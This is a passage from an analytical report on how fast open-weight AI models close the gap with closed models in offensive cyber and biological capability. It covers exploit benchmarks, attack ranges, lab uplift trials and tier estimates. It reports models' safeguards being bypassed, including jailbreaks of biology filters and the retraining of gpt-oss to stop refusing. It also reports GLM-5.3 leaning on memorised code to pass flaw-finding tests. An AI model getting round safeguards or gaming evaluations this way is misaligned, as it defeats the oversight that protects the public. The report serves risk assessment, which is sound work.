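Twelve days later, Anthropic published a more alarming account. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued that models comparable to Mythos Preview had now reached malicious users. Kumari (2026) reports their main figures in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error (about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent), so the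 two models are indistinguishable on this test.

On Anthropic's benchmark for exploiting compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working exploit.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells closed models and restricts access to its Mythos line, so it gains if governments conclude that open releases are dangerous. This is a reason to give less weight to its private benchmark, which outsiders cannot rerun, and to the sessions with its own researchers. ExploitBench is public, so other laboratories can check the comparison.

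Exploit rates from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Anthropic's team recorded complete exploits in 14% of Mythos Preview's attempts, whereas UK AISI and CAISI recorded arbitrary code execution on 49% of the same benchmark's flaws for the best models they tested. The two groups probably tested different models and set different budgets or criteria for success. A planner can compare two models within one laboratory's results, but not Kimi K3's zero from one laboratory with GLM-5.3's 12% from another.

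The security firm Irregular tested whole attacks. It gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios modelled on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen the same progression in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Counting from that date would put GLM-5.3 more than eight months behind closed models, about twice CAISI's estimate.

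Irregular also found that memorisation can distort tests of vulnerability discovery in general. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, memorised code contributed to the answer, because a model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed. Closed models also used memorised code. Such tests can overstate a model's ability to find unknown flaws, because a program with an unknown flaw has no correct version to remember.

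In a further government assessment that appeared on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026). All these evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models, but they disagree on how close it came to the frontier.

There is less dispute about GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, and report no successes against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. These rates make little difference to the access condition because the model's weights are public.

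### How Epoch's Cyber ECI works

Epoch AI's separate cyber index, the Cyber ECI, draws on many more benchmarks than any single evaluator runs. According to its documentation, Epoch first refits its general index with the 34 cyber benchmarks added, which gives each cyber benchmark a difficulty and a slope on the general scale. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

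The resulting Cyber ECI has the same units as the general index but, like Epoch's indices for maths and software engineering, cannot show whether its domain has advanced faster than general capability, because the fit absorbs faster growth into the slopes of the tests. Suppose that a gain of ten general points takes a model from 50% to 73% on a cyber test, and the fit gives the test a slope of 0.1. If cyber skills had grown twice as fast, the same general gain would have taken the model to 88%. The fit would then give the test a slope of 0.2, and the model's Cyber ECI would still rise by ten points.

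A single model that does much better at cyber than its contemporaries still appears above the trend, because the slopes reflect the pattern across all models. The rescaling also does not distort lags measured in months.

Mythos Preview jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI also gave two reasons why many observers had seen no difference between the two models. First, some published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April 2026. Second, several of the tests that people first used for the comparison were close to saturation, and the gap became obvious on newer ones such as ExploitBench.

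The first version of the index, in June 2026, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds an exploit for a known flaw. Finding flaws is a different skill, and the evidence of a jump in that skill is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

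Epoch AI also cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has selected is easier than finding it in a whole program. Still, if the ability to find flaws spread before the ability to exploit them, this would show up only in the ladder's separate note on zero-days.

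In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai was due to publish the weights in late August, so a lag of that length points to late January or February 2026, around the release of Opus 4.6. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag points to late April, just after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 had therefore matched the April jump by CAISI's estimate but not by Epoch AI's.

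I expect part of the disagreement comes from training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit flaws, so it should do best on the benchmarks closest to that skill, and its advantage should be smaller on an index that also counts cyber ranges and other tests.

### Networks that resemble real companies

Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has no route planted by its designers. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, with single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on each machine and a separate workstation for administrators.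 The model must obtain an administrator's credential for the research department without hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are decisive about the success rate, unlike the ten-run results on The Last Ones. With eleven successes in eleven runs, the 95% interval for the true rate has a lower bound of 71%. Between a July release and a September release, the frontier went from no successes to success in every run.

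However, the network was easier than the ladder's C3. It had no security team, human or automated, to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the patches dated from before September 2026. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though it gave them no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The models could therefore skip the first part of a real attack, breaking in from outside.

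Those results include no open-weight model, but a smaller test in November included one. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated company networks for the test. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's summary of a WIRED report, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder network, where the model had to break into one company and use it to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

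If Vals weighted the two networks equally, these figures imply that DeepSeek scored slightly higher on the easier one, 78% to 75%. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. Two networks are a small sample, and a model that meets two thirds of the objectives does not necessarily complete two thirds of attacks.

### Why the lags disagree

The table lists the estimates by model. The figures in months for Kimi K3, and for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and in Irregular's scenarios, come from subtracting release dates. The others are the evaluators' own figures or follow directly from the closed model the evaluators named as the match.

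| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones (AISI) | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All domains (CAISI) | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (AISI) | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | All domains (CAISI) | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | First completion of The Last Ones | Under 4 |
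| GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment (CAISI) | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench (Anthropic) | Nearly 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Attack scenarios (Irregular) | More than 8 |

Task length accounts for much of the spread. Both models that AISI tested were further behind on the network than on short tasks. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building single exploits but completed few of Irregular's long scenarios, and DeepSeek did worse relative to OpenAI's model on the longer of the two Vals networks. This pattern is more credible than any single number in the table because four evaluators with different tests and interests found results that fit it.

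The token limit had little effect on the comparison on short tasks. When AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. On the ranges, a common limit of 100 million tokens ignores differences in price. A run of that length costs $85 with Opus 4.6, and the same money would buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or about seven billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker's budget is in dollars, so comparing models at equal cost could shorten the lag. More tokens would not help a model that was stuck, though, as GLM-5.2 may have been at step 11.

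The price difference is just as large when the models are equally reliable. On short tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28, so about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5.

The measured lags are probably slightly too long, because AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it underestimated their capabilities a little. A funded group could also retrain the weights for hacking. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests, and their overall cyber estimate for it rests on ExploitBench alone.

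The evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so they measured the open-weight model's lag against versions that the public cannot use. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks run with every model's normal safeguards in place. An open-weight model may be the first source of a capability that a skilled individual without privileged access can use, however far it lags behind the frontier.

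Undefended targets have the opposite effect. On The Last Ones, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a weaker model can keep making mistakes until something works. Active defenders would make that harder, so the lag on a defended network is probably longer than any figure in the table, though nobody has measured it yet.

### Where each model stands on the ladder

These results are enough to assign levels to the main models, though most of the assignments need a qualification. The levels describe capability, and the second column shows how each model can be accessed, which determines which class of actors has that capability.

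| Model | Access | Most relevant evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Download, June 2026 | Step 11 of 32 on average | C1 probable |
| Kimi K3 | Download, planned for July 2026 | One complete attack in ten runs | C1 probable, C2 not ruled out |
| GLM-5.3 | Download, August 2026 | Three of 13 attack scenarios, at least once each | C1 probable, C2 not ruled out |
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners, April 2026 | First to complete The Last Ones | C1 shown, C2 probable |
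| GPT-6 Astra | Customers, with safeguards, September 2026 | Zero Energy in 11 of 11 runs | C2 probable, C3 not ruled out |

C1 is only "probable" for the open-weight models because the ladder's wording is too loose. It requires success in half of attempts to exploit a known flaw but does not specify how well protected the software is. GLM-5.3 would fail on Chrome's V8, where it built complete exploits 12% of the time, but would very likely pass on a neglected office server. Epoch AI found that the model could turn published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A skilled individual with $50,000 could pay for about 50 of those. A writer using the ladder should name a type of software at C1.

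Mythos Preview misses a firm C2 because the ladder requires two ranges, and on AISI's second, Cooling Tower, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Every other model AISI had tested there failed each time, as Epoch AI notes. GPT-6 Astra passes on Zero Energy, which is harder than C2 requires. It also completed nine of ten scenarios in Irregular's tests, which is strong support, though that figure doesn't measure the share of attempts that succeeded. OpenAI's Critical designation would place Astra at C4. The independent tests neither confirm nor contradict that, since none had active defenders.

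For a skilled individual who relies on downloads, the entry at the end of 2026 would therefore be "C1 probable, C2 not ruled out". At the level above, the main barrier is no longer money but the safeguards on the hosted model. A median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, so even a novice's $1,000 would cover five runs.

A planner who relied on lags in general benchmarks would have dated several of these entries wrongly, some too late and others too early. CAISI's overall score placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, but its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model two months newer, so the general score would have predicted that level of cyber ability too late. For Kimi K3, the prediction would have been too early. Artificial Analysis rated it comparable to GPT-5.5 in general, which would suggest that anyone could download GPT-5.5's hacking skills in July 2026, but in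 the cyber tests Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution.

For GLM-5.3, whether the general lag matches the cyber lag depends on whose cyber estimate the planner trusts. Epoch AI measured a general lag of four months for early 2026, which agrees with CAISI's cyber estimate but is two to three months shorter than Epoch's own cyber estimate. The comparison is rough because the general figure predates GLM-5.3.

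The same difference applies at the next level. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. Adding four months gives January 2027 for an open-weight model that can do the same, and adding Epoch's six to seven gives March or April. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects such a model in 2027, Diario TI reports, which implies a lag of four to sixteen months. He advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

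## Applying biological tiers to released models

Planners have much less evidence for biology than for cyber, because a full test of uplift needs volunteers, a laboratory and several weeks. There is plenty of evidence about B1 (planning work and solving laboratory problems on paper), much less about B2 (doing the laboratory work for a known threat) and very little about B3 (developing a more dangerous one).

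### Written tests

WMDP's multiple-choice questions, which supplied the 2024 correlations, are now mainly of historical interest. Scores partly reflect test-taking skill, and developers can train on the questions because they are public. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did so deliberately in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when they tried to make an OpenAI model as dangerous as possible. A high score alone does not place a model above B0.

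The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work. The non-profit SecureBio wrote its 322 questions about practical virology, with an emphasis on working out why an experiment has failed. Some questions include images. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio has evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before.

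However, SecureBio often gives each expert only a subset of the questions, so the experts did not all answer the same ones. On its test of very rare knowledge, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

Refusals also distort the rankings. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, yet on the rest it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly everything. The questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses, so Opus 4 isn't necessarily more capable. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer could understate a model's capability, because someone who removed the safeguards might get correct answers.

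The AI Security Institute keeps its questions private and requires open-ended answers. It reports the best models' scores relative to a baseline from people with doctorates in relevant subjects, so the model scores below are approximate conversions. They cover models released up to October 2025.

| Test | Experts | Best model | Success rate multiplied by | Failure rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
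| General biology questions | 38% | 61% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 83% | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The troubleshooting result passes the ladder's rule of doubled successes or halved failures because it meets the failure criterion, while the general questions meet neither. But the table compares a model working alone with experts, whereas the ladder compares people who have a model with people who do not. Experts would gain as much as the table suggests if they always adopted the model's answer, but might gain nothing if they trusted their own judgement instead. B1 is therefore probable for experts but has not been shown.

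### Written help for novices

The AI Security Institute had novices, people without a scientific background, write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

An odds ratio is not a ratio of success rates, so it takes a small calculation to compare it with the ladder's rule. If a share p of the internet group succeeds, the share of the group with models is:

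4.7p / (1 + 3.7p)

| Internet only | With models | Rule met by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | Successes more than doubled |
| 30% | 67% | Both |
| 50% | 82% | Failures more than halved |

An odds ratio of 4 or more satisfies the rule whatever the internet group's success rate, so the central estimate puts novices at B1. At 2.8, the bottom of the interval, the result would fail the rule if between 22% and 56% of the internet group had succeeded.

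The institute scored protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. It also carried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scale. The results are good evidence that the closed models of 2025 had brought novices to B1, although the institute does not say which models it used. B2 requires a hands-on trial, so the results are not evidence for that tier.

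### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do the work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

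The tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

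The trial's design suits the ladder. The network blocked every known AI tool for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results, so that group had roughly the tools people had before chatbots. The other group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured capability separately from safeguards.

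| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was only one person, which is too small to mean anything. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference in cell culture just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). Cell culture was one of several secondary comparisons, so this result is only suggestive.

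The group with models did get further, leading at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked and completing cell culture about six days sooner. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to pool the evidence from all five tasks, using a statistical model in which results on one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42 on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the three core tasks together (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

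Halving the failures is not achievable when more than nine in ten people fail, so B2 requires doubling the success rate. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the published intervals imply about a 13% chance that the true factor is 2 or more for a typical task, and about a 7% chance for the core sequence. B2 also requires success in one attempt in ten. Counting each participant as one attempt, four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. The models of mid-2025 probably did not bring novices to B2, but the trial does not rule it out.

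The trial's finding of no significant difference is limited evidence that models don't help, because success rates were much lower than expected. The researchers had planned for rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The pooled estimate is more informative, but it relies on the assumption that progress in growing cells is related to the chance of producing a virus.

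Some conditions were also easier than those a real novice would face. The 156 hours fit within the ladder's one-month limit for a novice, but the laboratory and materials would cost far more than its $1,000 limit. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Both groups would have done worse outside the trial. It is less clear what would happen to the ratio between them, since models might help people obtain equipment, or a lack of equipment might stop everyone equally.

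The models have also changed. GPT-5 became available four weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, and the only two models that SecureBio has seen beat every expert on its virology test are newer. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The right entry for novices with the closed models of 2026 is "B2 not ruled out".

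### Why expert answers gave novices so little

To succeed, a novice has to know what to do and be able to do it. Suppose half of novices can find the right instructions on the internet, and one in ten of those can carry them out. Then 5% succeed. If a model raises the first share from 50% to 90% and doesn't change the second, 9% succeed. Far more novices would know what to do, but in groups the size of those in the trial, about seven would succeed instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

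Hands-on skill is part of the explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like. But cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it takes manual skill, was fairly easy, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and there the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which are errors unrelated to manual skill. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. The AI Security Institute saw a similar weakness in its 2025 tests, in which models could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA.

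A novice is also poorly equipped to notice such mistakes. Experts write the questions in tests such as SecureBio's, using technical language and including the relevant details. But a beginner may not know which details matter, or what to ask next when an answer fails. In the trial, 40% of participants who had models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

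The evidence on this last point conflicts. The AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used it more did better. The institute gives no success rate for a comparison group, and keen participants might both ask more questions and work more carefully, so these findings don't establish that the model improved performance.

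How soon novices reach B2 depends on which of these obstacles matters most. If it is wrong sequences, the lag could be short, because the next generation of models could stop making those errors. A lack of manual skill would hold people back for longer, unless they can avoid the manual work. In one of SecureBio's tests, models write code for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and GPT-5.5, like other frontier models, did better than the median expert. Few novices have a laboratory robot, though, so for now this ability helps funded groups more.

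### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and at least $1 million for computing, which corresponds to a funded group on the ladder.

They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none of them, which did not damage its general ability. They then trained it to answer biological questions with a web browser. This training used public tests, OpenAI's own data, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

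On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. But on finding errors in protocols, the retrained model still scored below the level of a strong expert (54%), even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

The closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3 without its refusals. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biological tests, lower on the other three, and about the same on average across four tests from SecureBio. Since o3 was released in April 2025, the SecureBio results imply a lag of less than four months. However, o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model in biology. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold, but in July 2025 it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High.

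OpenAI had a commercial interest in concluding that the release was safe, although SecureBio's part in the testing is some reassurance. The study also compared a retrained gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that nobody had retrained, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge underestimates the rivals. This strengthens their conclusion about gpt-oss, because the release added even less to what was available than the measured difference. But the study gives only a minimum for how dangerous the best open-weight model could become, which is what a planner wants to know.

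OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biological text in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose much stricter filtering removed nearly all the relevant documents. But a planner should not expect a longer biological lag merely because a developer says it has reduced such data.

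### Later open-weight models

The main evidence on GLM-5.2's biology capabilities is SaferAI's finding that it was a few months behind the leading closed models. The Next Web, which relays the finding from TechCrunch, adds that the model refused none of the dual-use biological tasks. "A few months" is too vague to date a tier, but the finding suggests that GLM-5.2 was at least close to the closed models of late 2025, which had already helped novices write feasible protocols. B1 is therefore probable for a novice who relies on downloaded models.

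CAISI also put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2, but recorded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a fluent but completely wrong reply would count as full compliance. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. These results are useful for judging safeguards, but they don't show which level of the ladder the model has reached. CAISI's general science tests don't show this either, because they mix biology with physics and chemistry and barely separate the leading models. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, although CAISI rates GLM-5.2 well below the strongest American models overall.

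Some developers assess a model's risk by comparing it with other models instead of placing it on the ladder. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the Beam model's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models, so releasing it would add little risk. That may be correct, but the baseline for this comparison shifts as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues, who used the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss, warned that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a High or Critical level.

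Shanghai AI Lab (2025) used absolute levels instead. For biological and chemical risk, it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone", the middle of three zones. It said firmer claims would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen.

None of this provides a dated estimate like the one the AI Security Institute (AISI) has made for cyber. The closest equivalent in biology is the comparison of gpt-oss with o3, which is more than a year old. It would be a mistake to fill the gap with AISI's general lag estimate of four to eight months, because that comes from a general index and from METR's tests, which consist mostly of software and reasoning tasks.

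### Models built for biology

The models discussed so far are language models with knowledge of biology. Other developers train models on proteins or genomes instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of a protein, and ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that should fold into a given structure. These models cannot solve maths problems or fix software, so a general capability index does not cover them.

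These tools matter most for B3, since designing something new is what they are for. They also spread separately from language models, and an actor may need both. If T is the date on which a class of actors gains access, then:

T(design) = the later of T(tool) and T(skill to use it)

The skill can come from a person or from a language model that operates the tool. Suppose a developer publishes a design tool in March 2026, a closed language model becomes able to operate it well in January 2027, and an open-weight model does in August 2027. A funded group with its own specialists has the capability from March 2026. A skilled individual without that training has to wait until August 2027, or until January 2027 if he can get past the closed model's safeguards. The seven-month lag between the closed and open-weight models doesn't affect the specialists.

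SecureBio measures the language model's side of this with nine tasks that follow a protein design project from planning to checking the result. When SecureBio excluded refusals, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other frontier models, but it refused so often that few attempts were left to judge. Even when it refused, the model sometimes offered a safer alternative and solved part of the original problem while working on it. On one task, it refused in every run but still earned marks.

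Good results on these tasks would not be enough for B3. They show that a model can choose and run the right software, but a design that looks good on a computer may not work in a living cell. SecureBio's conversations with the model are somewhat more worrying. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of GPT-5.5. When one described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those of a real study that had not yet been published. SecureBio thought the model was probably less useful to novices because it tended to withhold practical detail. It also thought the model might help experienced people find the bottlenecks in a project and use design tools.

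A scenario writer should therefore record specialised tools separately, noting what each one designs, who can obtain it and how much skill it takes to use. Including them in the lag figure for open-weight language models would hide the most important fact about them, that an expert may not need a language model.

### Which cells the evidence fills

The table applies the ladder to novices and to experts, who are practising biologists in a funded group. The columns for closed models describe what those models could do with their safeguards off.

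| Level | Novices, closed models | Novices, open-weight models | Experts, closed models | Experts, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Shown for models of 2025 | Probable by June 2026 | Probable | Probable |
| B2 | Not shown for models of mid-2025, not ruled out since | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| B3 | Empty | Empty | Not ruled out | Empty |

An empty cell means that these results are inconclusive. Governments and developers may well have unpublished evidence. The B1 entry for experts with open-weight models is the least certain of the filled cells. It assumes that GLM-5.2 can match the closed models of late 2025 at troubleshooting, but the retrained gpt-oss of 2025 still fell short of strong experts at finding errors in protocols.

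The ladder's other two classes, skilled individuals and states, are harder to place. Skilled individuals fall somewhere between the novices and the experts, and a trial with beginners is weak evidence about people who can already do the work. A comparison with the typical doctorate holder is also weak evidence about states, because they have their own specialists and laboratories.

What a novice can obtain from a closed model depends on its safeguards, which tend to be stronger in biology than in other areas. The AI Security Institute tested two systems released six months apart for jailbreaks that would work on a wide range of biological requests. It broke the first in ten minutes with a public method. The second took an expert more than seven hours and required a new method. A novice would probably have needed far longer, so B1 with a closed model may be out of reach for many novices even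 though the model has the capability. Safeguards on an open-weight model don't last, so the date in the third column of the table is the one to plan around.

At the end of 2026, the entry for a novice who relies on downloaded models is "B1 probable, B2 not ruled out". The cyber entry for a skilled individual is similar, "C1 probable, C2 not ruled out", but is based on very different evidence. Evaluators in cyber tests have watched open-weight models attempt whole network attacks and counted how often they failed. B2 is not ruled out because the hands-on biological trial tested closed models that are now more than a year old.

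## Estimating tiers when data are missing

Half of the cells in the biological table are empty, and several entries in the cyber table are based on ten runs or fewer. A planner who has to fill in the variable should first find out why a result is missing, because the reason affects what can be used in its place.

### Why hazard results are scarce

Some results exist but are confidential. AISI's chemical and biological team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). AISI publishes more about cyber, but even there it kept its 2025 measurements of the open-weight lag internal until July 2026. Some makers of biological design tools also publish only part of a tool's method and data, for commercial reasons or to limit misuse. When results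 are missing, an outsider cannot tell whether evaluators found something alarming or did not test for it.

Trials with people are expensive. The laboratory trial with novices took 153 participants and eight weeks, and was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. In that trial, 6.6% of people succeeded with the internet alone. At that baseline, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Cyber evaluators mostly test models working alone, which is cheaper. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models that solved its Zero Energy range could help a human attacker.

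Evaluators also keep many test questions private so that models won't have seen them before. Scale AI worked with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale says that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so the data had to be new to them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Because the questions are private, a planner who wants a score for next month's open-weight release has to wait for someone who has them to run the test. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a similar arrangement in biology, where SecureBio licenses its evaluations to frontier developers.

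Sometimes evaluators lack access. Because Moonshot's hosting limited the tests of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave its cyber estimate a wider interval than those of other models. Open-weight models also get fewer tests. The main biology evidence on GLM-5.2 is still a single SaferAI finding, relayed by The Next Web. All three models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) are from OpenAI, though AISI expects to test other laboratories' models later.

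A test can also become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, AISI could not have calculated a reliable time horizon. A follower that also reaches the top of a saturated test will appear to have caught up, so saturation makes lags look shorter than they are.

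Too little elicitation can distort a lag in either direction. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by the firm Lyptus Research on 291 hacking tasks. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimates that this time horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about as much as ten months of progress:

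log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

Lyptus also found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. An evaluator who gave the larger budget only to the closed models could have reported a lag well over twice as long. Evaluators can also treat models unequally in other ways. For example, Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous, but not its open-weight rivals.

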